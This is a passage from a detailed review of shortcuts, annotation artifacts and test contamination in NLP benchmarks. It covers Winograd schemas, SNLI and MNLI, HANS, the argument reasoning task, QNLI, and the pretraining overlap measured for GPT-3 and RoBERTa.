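| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

WSC273 clearly contains clues. In one schema, Sam is walking on crutches with two broken ankles, and "they" should soon be better or, in its twin, unnecessary. RoBERTa solved the nonsense versions of both sentences, presumably because "unnecessary" fits crutches and not ankles. It also solved the trophy schema, which three human judges had not marked as associative. Elazar and colleagues suspect that this famous example was in RoBERTa's pretraining text.

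These clues are too weak to account for most of the 79.4%. If RoBERTa used clues to solve some pairs and guessed on the rest, a pair score of 40.4% would mean that it solved about a fifth of the pairs with clues. Without Trichelair's 37 sentences, the nonsense scores fall to 34.4% and 25.0% by pair, but the score on whole sentences is almost unchanged at 79.1%.

Elazar and colleagues strengthen this point in an appendix, where they also report results for RoBERTa trained with the blank-filling method, whose advantages Liu and colleagues had measured in 2020. This version scored 80.9% by pair on whole sentences, but 29.8% and 22.3% on the two kinds of nonsense. It still got about 60% of the nonsense right by item, so some clues remained, but it did at least as well on real sentences as the other version, with less apparent help from those clues.

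WinoGrande has fewer clues by this measure, but its questions without a twin seem to be easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set and 71.5% on the 568 questions with a twin, which implies about 84% on the rest.

### Testing without Winograd training

Elazar and colleagues' more basic objection to these scores was that the models had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions. No training set can cover all commonsense facts, so they argued that a model should acquire its common sense elsewhere, and that training on such questions should only teach it the format. Otherwise, the model may learn facts that also come up in the test. For example, one WinoGrande training sentence depends on steel being harder than wood, and a schema in WSC273 depends on the strength of a steel ball.

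They therefore tested models with no Winograd training at all. They put the correct noun in the pronoun's place and blanked out the changed word instead, so that the model reads "the trophy is too ___" and has to give "large" a higher probability than "small". For the suitcase it has to do the opposite. These are some of the results, including those for ALBERT, another relative of BERT:

| Model | WSC273, by item | WSC273, by pair | WinoGrande, by item | WinoGrande, by pair |
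|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.4 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 20.8 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT scored well above chance on WSC273, even without the associative sentences. Elazar and colleagues discounted this result because of the clues in WSC273. They relied on WinoGrande, where every pair score was below 25%, and concluded that all the models "perform randomly".

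That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own figures. A program that guesses gets both twins right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. RoBERTa's WinoGrande percentages imply that it got both right in 12.5% of pairs, both wrong in only 2.8%, and exactly one right in the remaining 84.7%, where it preferred the same word for both nouns. When its preference did change from one noun to the other, it changed correctly more than four times as often as incorrectly, and for ALBERT the ratio is six to one.

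A model can easily produce this pattern if it has some relevant knowledge but also a strong preference for common words. Suppose it gives "large" a probability of 0.30 and "small" 0.05 after "the trophy is too", and gives them 0.20 and 0.15 after "the suitcase is too". It picks "large" both times and gets no credit for the pair. But replacing "trophy" with "suitcase" tripled the probability of "small", which is the right adjustment. Trinh and Le had a similar problem in 2018, when their full score favoured common nouns.

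WinoGrande is also a questionable choice for judging whether high Winograd scores showed understanding, because its filter removed examples that were easy for RoBERTa. Elazar and colleagues themselves suggest that its sentences are less natural than Levesque's, which could lower the scores of a model trained only on ordinary text.

Finally, Elazar and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande examples. ALBERT's pair score rose from 17% with no training to 53% with 2,000 examples, but only to 64% with 16,000. They took the slow later improvement as evidence that training is a poor way to acquire common sense, which seems right. But 2,000 examples can't contain many of the facts that new questions require, so the quick early improvement more likely came from ALBERT learning to use knowledge it already had. Elazar and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it open.

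### Rewording the schemas

If a model understands a sentence, its answer should stay the same when the sentence is reworded in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested this on models and people. They took the 285 sentences of the longer public collection and reworded each one in up to seven such ways. They changed the tense, made singular nouns plural, swapped men's names for women's, put the sentence in the passive, inserted a relative clause, added an adverb, or replaced the candidates with synonyms or other names. For example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark" became "Lucy explained her theory to Emma". This produced 1,760 new sentences, and three paid workers answered each one.

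The table gives accuracy on the original and reworded sentences, and stability, which is how often the answer stayed the same after rewording.

| | Original sentences | Reworded, average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| RoBERTa, no fine-tuning | 69.8 | 64.3 | 79.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned by Kocijan's method | 72.3 | 70.0 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 |
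| Counting word associations | 54.4 | 54.2 | 96.3 |

When the names changed gender, RoBERTa without fine-tuning kept its answer in only 61% of sentences and its accuracy fell to 54%, though the change had no bearing on the correct answer. People kept their answers 93% of the time. They had more trouble with passives and relative clauses, which take more effort to read. Some of the rewording was also clumsy, as in "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel", so the human scores are probably a little low. Three linguistics students reviewed the 99 sentences that the workers had got wrong. They judged 10 ambiguous and answered 67 of the other 89 correctly.

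Without fine-tuning, BERT often ignored the phrase that determines who a pronoun refers to. In one schema, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and soon spots her "since she always has good luck", so "she" is Alice. In the other version, "she" always wears a red turban, so "she" is Jade. BERT strongly favored Alice in both.

After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa was about as stable as people and lost less accuracy than they did. When Abdou and colleagues scored twins together, its loss was small and close to that of people. A separate run with only 2,558 training examples produced most of the improvement.

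The word-association method in the bottom row was the most stable of all but barely beat guessing, so stability does not prove understanding. RoBERTa was both stable and highly accurate, which is much harder to get from a quirk of the original wording. Abdou and colleagues still considered it an open question whether this was a real advance in reasoning, because people cope with the rewordings without having practised on thousands of similar sentences.

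Researchers have continued to rewrite these tests. *WinoWhat* (2025) presents paraphrased WinoGrande sentences and describes other recent test sets for which language models generated new schemas or altered old ones.

### The inventors' verdict

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues accept that programs have largely overcome the challenge as Levesque set it. The group includes Davis and Morgenstern, who helped to develop the challenge. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate measure of common sense, but they conclude that the challenge did not measure common sense adequately.

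They blame two assumptions in particular. The first was that resolving pronouns could stand in for common sense in general, which nobody had argued for carefully enough. The second was that a program must solve the problem the way people do. A reader works out who is ungrateful from knowing what it means to pay for someone's education, but a network trained on enough text may find the answer another way. The schemas also cover only part of common sense. For example, they rarely involve people's beliefs about each other's beliefs, and they leave out pronouns that refer to something the text never names.

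In 2015 Davis was prepared to draw a much bigger conclusion from success at resolving pronouns. When statistical methods turned out to be enough for the task, he and his co-authors concluded instead that it had been the wrong test and that Hofstadter's warning had been correct.

Changing one's mind in this way can be reasonable, but it risks circularity. In their 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues called Google-proofness the least achievable of Levesque's conditions, and cited the success of language models as a sign of this. If every success by a language model is taken to mean that the question was too easy, no language model could ever pass. The argument needs evidence that a program fails at something it should be able to do if it understood.

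*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* offers some evidence that high scores did not show understanding. Programs that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it, though Davis had noted earlier that people are not good at explaining these answers either. Kocijan and colleagues also list nonsensical replies from language models and basic mistakes by vision systems and robots. Those systems date from 2022 or earlier, so the examples don't show what current models can do. They do support the narrower point that, at the time, a program could score 90% on Winograd schemas and still lack common sense elsewhere.

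### The case for real progress

Associative sentences, clues in the wording and sensitivity to names explain a good part of the 2018 scores but much less of RoBERTa's, so they don't fully account for the improvement on pronouns.

Kocijan and colleagues also suggest that a fine-tuned model may be able to use what it knows only for resolving pronouns, but one of Sakaguchi's results counts against this. COPA asks which of two statements is the more likely cause or effect of a third, which doesn't require resolving an ambiguous pronoun. RoBERTa scored 84.4% on COPA after training on WinoGrande alone, 86.4% after training on COPA alone, and 90.6% after training on both. Some of the 84.4% may come from pretraining rather than from WinoGrande, but in either case the model was applying its knowledge to a task other than pronoun resolution.

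The best evidence comes from GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI described in 2020. It scored 88.3% on WSC273 without any fine-tuning, only about two points below RoBERTa's record. The objection that a model learned the answers from a large set of practice questions doesn't apply here, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis leaves out systems of this kind. GPT-3's pretraining text did include some of the WSC273 questions, so that score is less certain. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 77.7% with at most a few dozen examples to show it the format, while RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000.

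## Shortcuts and leaks in other language benchmarks, 2016 to 2020

Most language tests of the 2010s had no twin sentences to guard against shortcuts, and between 2016 and 2020 researchers found stronger clues to the answers in several of them than in the Winograd schemas. These clues came from the people who wrote the questions, the kinds of sentence that were common in the training data, or the way researchers turned one dataset into another.

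### Clues left by the people who wrote the questions

In the Story Cloze task of 2016, a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best result at the time with a simple classifier that used the writing style of the endings and ignored the story. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to NLI in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained a network on the hypotheses alone and compared its accuracy with the majority-class baseline. If the answer depends on the premise, such a network should do no better than the baseline.

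Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same test in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, using fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. Both groups tested MNLI, the largest dataset in GLUE, and its predecessor SNLI, a 2015 collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. For both datasets, paid online workers had read a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and written three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

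These are Gururangan and colleagues' results, in percent. MNLI has one test set from the same kinds of text as its training set and one from other kinds.

| | SNLI | MNLI, same kinds of text | MNLI, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

To find the clues, they ranked words by how much more often each one occurs with a label than it would by chance:

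PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The words near the top of the ranking suggest how the workers got through the job quickly:

| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | Adding a detail or a reason that the premise does not give |
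| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Denying the premise, or putting the people in it to sleep |

The word "cat" is probably a clue to the label because so many of the photos show dogs. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. Length is also a clue. Half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote many of those by deleting words from the premise.

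The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and phrases that give a purpose, like "to catch a stick", became a sign of a neutral hypothesis.

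Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and sorted them by how their makers had produced the sentence pairs. In some, workers wrote the hypotheses. In others, a program paired the sentences and workers only judged the pairs. A program produced the rest by converting datasets built for other purposes.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 34.3 | 69.0 |
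| MNLI (development set) | Written by workers | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | Judged by workers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Judged by workers | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | Judged by workers | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Judged by workers | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Judged by workers | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | Converted | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Converted | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The two datasets with hypotheses written to order have the largest gains relative to the majority-class baseline. In percentage points, though, SPR gains slightly more than MNLI, so datasets built by other methods are also vulnerable. SPR's hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because a program that gets such items right is using a fact about the world.

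DPR is the set of Winograd-like sentences that Kocijan and colleagues later used to train BERT. Its NLI version repeats the whole sentence in the hypothesis, with a candidate in the pronoun's place, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". Poliak and colleagues note that this should help a program given only the hypothesis, since the premise adds no information. The network still did no better than a constant answer, which is the result the twin design is supposed to produce. But the best published system given both sentences scored only 49.5%, so the result may be due as much to the networks of 2018 as to the data.

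GLUE's organisers, Wang and colleagues, knew about these results. They wrote a small diagnostic set by hand to go with the nine tasks, and tested it with hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI. These scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three labels. The test rules out the clues found in SNLI and MNLI, but not clues specific to the new set.

Hypothesis-only models are still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained model related to BERT, to help make NLI models depend less on such clues.

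### Rules that the training data rarely contradicts

A dataset can also encourage a shortcut that depends on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI were following three simple rules, each a special case of the one before:

1. Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
2. Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words.
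3. Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

These rules are wrong in general but work well on MNLI. The overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong one for 261, so it is right 89% of the time. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise only, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A network can handle those by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the first.

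McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from sentence templates. For each rule, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then filled in each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 examples in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. For example, doctors can pay actors and actors can pay doctors, so only the grammar determines the answer.

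They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. These are its scores on HANS:

| Rule | An example where the rule fails | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
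| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

BERT's average score over the six groups is about 55%, slightly above what random guessing would give, but the separate scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. A similar pattern could go unnoticed on WNLI, which reports only a single accuracy figure.

BERT's accuracy varied across types of sentence pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second. It was 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

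People found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers scored about the same when the answer was "entailment" (75%) as when it was not (77%), so they don't seem to have been using the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

BERT's scores also vary a lot between training runs or setups. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned both sizes of BERT on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The last three columns give accuracy on the examples where each rule fails.

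| Network | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (McCoy and colleagues) | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT-base (Chien and Kalita) | 84 | 55 | 9 | 5 |
| BERT-large (Chien and Kalita) | 86 | 83 | 31 | 45 |

The two BERT-base networks are the same size and score the same on MNLI, but on sentences with the subject and object swapped, one scores 0% and the other 73%. MNLI accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. Chien and Kalita attribute the larger network's better handling of grammar to its extra layers. That may be right, but the gap between the two BERT-base networks is a reason to be careful when comparing single runs.

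### Clues in single words

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a program reads a claim and a reason for it, and chooses which of two unstated assumptions, or warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, while the wrong one, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

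Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who created the task, trained some simple networks and a language model on it with little success. They concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that it "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". BERT later scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, close to the average of about 80% for people with no training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the task supplies very little of the background knowledge the arguments depend on.

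They looked for words that gave the answer away and measured each one in two ways. A word's coverage is the share of items where it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items where the warrant containing the word is correct. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset.

On the test set, the productivity of "not" is only 52%. A program that chose the warrant with "not" where it could, and guessed elsewhere, would be right about 51.5% of the time. "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's 77%, although it is the clue people usually mention. BERT must also have used other words or combinations of words. Niven and Kao found that BERT depended on "not" less than simpler networks did.

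To measure the clues together, they trained BERT on incomplete arguments:

| What BERT reads | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 |

The warrants alone don't make an argument, yet BERT's best run with only the warrants was just six points lower than with the full argument. Niven and Kao attributed four of those points to the reason and two to the claim. Their explanation isn't convincing, because it relies on the luckiest runs, and the median run got worse when BERT saw a reason or a claim as well as the warrants.

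Their second experiment is much stronger. Since the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that other search engines all redirect to it. Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so the productivity of every word is exactly 50%, and so is the score of a program that ignores the claim. Levesque built the same protection into pairs of schemas.

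BERT trained on the original data had a median score of about 50% on the balanced test and scored 53% in its best run. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

This seems right for the networks they trained, but it does not rule out that BERT could have learned the task from better data. The original 1,210 training examples did little to make it use the claim. When Niven and Kao also balanced the training data, BERT scored above chance. They attributed this to word patterns shared between claims and warrants, and set up their test so that such patterns would not carry over from training.

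### Faults made by converting a dataset

A program can spot many of the false hypotheses in FN+, one of the converted datasets in Poliak and colleagues' survey, by their bad grammar. These hypotheses were generated automatically by replacing a word in the premise, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 44 were grammatical, compared with only 10 of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

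GLUE's QNLI task had a subtler problem. Its source was SQuAD, a 2016 dataset in which a program has to find the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. Wang and colleagues paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph, so that a program only had to judge whether a sentence contained the answer. They wanted to remove two things that had made SQuAD easier: the answer was always in the text, and the sentence containing it tended to share the most words with the question.

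They later admitted in a footnote that a system could solve the first release as an easier task than they had described, and they replaced it in January 2019. They did not explain what the easier task was, but the results of Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MT-DNN, strongly suggest that it was ranking. Instead of judging each sentence alone, their system collected the candidate sentences for a question and learned to give the right one the highest score. These are development scores, and all three systems start from BERT-large:

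| System | First release | Revised release |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging each sentence alone | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| BERT, ranking the sentences | 96.1 | |
| MT-DNN | 97.4 | 92.9 |

MT-DNN's lead over BERT falls from 6.9 points on the first release to 0.5 on the revised one. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) lists the first release as a ranking task and the revised one as ordinary classification, so most of the lead seems to have disappeared with the ranking trick.

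A standard calculation from the psychology of perception shows how much ranking is worth. Suppose a network gives every sentence a score, and the scores of right and wrong sentences follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. It can judge each sentence alone, using a cut-off halfway between the averages, or it can look at one right and one wrong sentence and pick the higher score. If the scores are independent, the expected accuracies are

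judging alone = Φ(*d* / 2)

picking one of two = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. BERT's 90.5% corresponds to a *d* of about 2.6, which gives 97% for picking one of two. The measured score was 96.1%, so BERT need not have understood the questions any better to make this gain.

Wang and colleagues believed that the revised release had removed the problem, but within months teams on the leaderboard were using ranking again. They searched the training set for other candidate sentences for a question, compared them, and marked one as the answer. Liu, Ott and colleagues used this method for RoBERTa's leaderboard entry, but acknowledged that it "significantly simplifies the task" and that the score is not directly comparable with BERT's. They therefore also reported a development score of 94.7% for judging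 each sentence alone. The leaderboard entry scored 98.9%, compared with a human score of 91.2%.

RoBERTa's two scores are not quite comparable, because the entry combined several networks and was scored on the test set. But the formula predicts 98.9% for a network that scores 94.7% without ranking, so ranking could account for the whole difference. A gain of 4.2 points on QNLI adds about 0.5 points to the GLUE average, much less than the 2.7 points RoBERTa gained from WNLI.

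On both WNLI and QNLI, teams raised their scores by comparing candidates that GLUE had presented separately. This restored Levesque's original task in WNLI, but in QNLI it brought back an assumption that the organisers had deliberately removed. Whether comparing candidates is a repair or a shortcut therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure.

### Why most faults raised scores and WNLI's lowered them

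| How the fault enters the data | Where it occurs | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Writers fall into habits that differ between labels | SNLI, MNLI, the argument task | Raises them |
| Few training examples contradict a simple rule | MNLI | Raises them on MNLI's own test set |
| A program produces false items that look wrong | FN+ | Raises them |
| Conversion separates items that a system can put back together | QNLI, WNLI's test set | Raises them for systems that do so |
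| Near-copies with opposite labels land in different sets | WNLI's development set | Lowers them |

Learning a pattern in training raises a network's test score if the pattern also holds in the test, and lowers it if the pattern is reversed there. Most benchmark makers split one pool of examples at random, so the clues in the training set also appear in the test set. Splitting WNLI's pool accidentally reversed the pattern, which is why jointly trained networks could score 9.9% on its development set. McCoy and colleagues deliberately reversed a pattern in HANS, so BERT could score 4% on part of it. Both scores are far below what guessing would give.

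Habernal and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem. When they added negated copies to the argument task's training set but not its test set, their networks' performance fell to chance. They suspected that the examples had become too similar for simple networks to tell apart.

Faults that lower scores are probably easier to notice than faults that raise them, because a team has more reason to look for a mistake after scoring 10% on a yes-or-no task than after setting a record. GLUE appeared in April 2018, and the trouble with WNLI had been acknowledged on its website by October. SNLI had been in use for about three years before Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues published the hypothesis-only results.

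### Telling a clue from an ability

A good score from a model given only the hypothesis proves that the hypothesis contains a clue to the label. A model given both sentences may not rely on that clue, and even if it does, it might still succeed without it.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out by dividing each test set in two. They called an item easy if fastText had got it right from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it had not. They then ran three strong NLI networks of the time on both parts:

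| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that the networks relied heavily on clues and that most of their success came from the easy items. But two-thirds of SNLI's test items are easy, so any good network would get most of its correct answers from them. A network that used only fastText's clues would get every hard item wrong, whereas DIIN got 72.7% of them right.

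A rough model shows how the same scores can reflect both a clue and an ability. Suppose a network answers a share *q* of the items from the clue and the rest from the meaning, and gets a share *a* of the rest right. Then

accuracy where the clue is right = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *a*

accuracy where the clue is wrong = (1 − *q*) × *a*

For DIIN on SNLI, *q* is about 0.21 and *a* is about 0.92. The same calculation for BERT on HANS's overlap examples gives a *q* of 0.79. These figures are rough. Hard items may be difficult for other reasons, which would make *q* too high, and they may contain clues that fastText missed, which would make *a* too high. Still, DIIN's results are consistent with it usually using the premise.

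Deleting the easy items would not solve the problem, because it can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They thought it better to balance clues across labels, as Niven and Kao later did.

Another approach is to train on one dataset and test on another, as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) proposes, since clues peculiar to the first should not help on the second. This works less well when the two datasets were made in the same way. For example, words like "nothing" signal contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI.

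HANS uses examples where a shortcut rule gives the wrong answer, so it shows whether a model follows the rule. A network that fails may have learned what it needed to answer correctly but not used it. McCoy and colleagues think this was true of BERT, because Yoav Goldberg had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. Training on MNLI had done little to make BERT use that ability when judging entailment.

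Researchers can test this explanation by retraining the network. Chien and Kalita describe a method called inoculation, which adds a few examples from the harder test to the training set. If the network still fails, its design or training is probably at fault. If it passes and does as well as before on the original test, the original training data caused the failure. If it passes but gets worse on the original test, the harder test may have its own peculiarities.

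McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples made from HANS's templates to MNLI's 393,000. Trained on the combined set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. By the logic of inoculation, BERT's earlier failures on HANS were due to MNLI. But BERT might have just memorised the thirty templates, so McCoy and colleagues retrained it several times, leaving out some templates each time and testing it on those.

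After the extra training, BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, although it had not trained on that template. It also learned that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not mean that the senators ran. But it overgeneralized. For sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", it answered 97% of the time that the first clause did not follow, a mistake it had not made before.

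They also tested the retrained network on another group's sentences, which compare two things, such as a cat and a dog, and then swap them. Where the overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

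## Test items in pretraining data, 2020 to 2026

WNLI's development set was misleading because the training set contained close copies of its items, which anyone could find by comparing two small files. Pretraining can create a similar problem, called contamination, when the hundreds of billions of words of web text used to train a model include the test questions. Contamination is much harder to check for, and even the model's developers may not know whether it has occurred.

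The public Winograd schemas are especially likely to appear in pretraining data because they have been online since the early 2010s and people quote them when explaining the challenge. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the pretraining text of BERT and RoBERTa. They found one passage with the line "check if you're as intelligent as a human", followed by a schema with both endings in brackets.

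A web page can contain a test question without its answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a huge collection of web pages called C4, treats copies with and without answers as separate problems. The distinction matters a lot for Winograd schemas because a page that only repeats the trophy sentence does not state what "it" refers to.

The same study found exact copies in C4 of 7 of the 146 premises (4.8%) and 3 of the 146 hypotheses (2.1%) in WNLI's test set. It found no labels from copies of the datasets that people had put online. T5, which scored 94.5% on WNLI, was pretrained on C4. Even if all seven premises had appeared with answers, they could have added at most five points to that score. Exact matching misses copies with small changes, so the true overlap may be larger.

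The public schemas leaked much more widely. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports a search of four large text collections for the test items of 82 datasets, counting an item only if all its parts were in one document. According to figures *WinoWhat* cites from this line of work, the RedPajama collection contains 58.2% of the Winograd schema items and The Pile contains about 30%. None of the four collections searched contained WinoGrande's test items.

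### Clean and dirty items in GPT-3's tests

OpenAI tried to remove test items from the training data before it trained GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a program searched for any run of 13 words that the training text shared with a test, then cut the run and some of the text around it. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI measured the remaining overlap instead.

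They first chose a run length for each test, based on how long its shorter items were, with a minimum of 8 words for ordinary text and a maximum of 13. For the Winograd schemas it was 9. They called an item "dirty" if any run of that length also occurred in the training collection, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and "clean" if none did. Then they compared GPT-3's accuracy on the two groups:

| Test | Items | Dirty items | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, dirty | Accuracy, clean |
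|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 273 | 164 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| SuperGLUE's Winograd task (development set) | 104 | 42 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WinoGrande (development set) | 1,267 | 0 | 77.7 | | 77.7 |

The dirty share of WSC273 is 45% in the main text of Brown and colleagues' paper, but 60% according to the counts in its appendix. Brown and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found 132 schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the one they used for testing.

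Judging by the clean items, GPT-3 would have scored about 86% on WSC273 without any leak, 2.4 points below its actual score. Even that difference may be due to chance, because the gap between dirty and clean items is about one standard error, and on SuperGLUE's version GPT-3 scored higher on the clean items.

This comparison has faults that could bias it in either direction. A run of nine words may match by coincidence, and the search may miss a copy with a few words changed. The search also covered the whole text collection, but GPT-3 was trained on only 40% of the filtered web pages in it, so some of the "dirty" items were never in its training data. The two groups may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the leak.

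Brown and colleagues checked whether clean items were simply harder in another test, PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. GPT-3 did worse on PIQA's clean items, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise. The researchers concluded that the clean items were probably harder, but they still put an asterisk beside their PIQA and Winograd scores.

### Sentences that are similar but not identical

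Emami and colleagues suspected that a near copy of a test item could help a model more than an exact copy. Reading the schema "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" many times doesn't show a model whom "he" refers to. A sentence in which Tom couldn't lift Melissa because "she" was so heavy does, because the pronoun's gender matches only Melissa.

To find such sentences, their program picked out the verb phrase from each half of a schema, here "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy". It then searched for sentences with both phrases in the same order, no more than ten words apart. It ranked the results with BM25, a formula that search engines use to judge how well a text matches a query:

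score = Σ IDF(*q*) × *f*(*q*) × (*k* + 1) / [*f*(*q*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*<sub>avg</sub>)]

The sum runs over the words *q* of the query. IDF(*q*) is larger for rarer words, *f*(*q*) is how many times the word occurs in the sentence, *L* is the sentence's length, *L*<sub>avg</sub> is the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. For the schema about the man and his son, a sentence about a very heavy box scored 26.5 and an exact copy scored 43.0.

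They compared accuracy on test items with at least one match and items with none. The number of items is in brackets.

| Test | BERT, match | BERT, no match | RoBERTa, match | RoBERTa, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 79.2 (53) | 69.5 (220) | 91.7 (252) | 85.7 (21) |
| DPR | 86.9 (246) | 83.9 (318) | 94.1 (306) | 91.8 (258) |
| WinoGrande | 59.1 (220) | 53.7 (1,047) | 55.8 (317) | 50.6 (950) |

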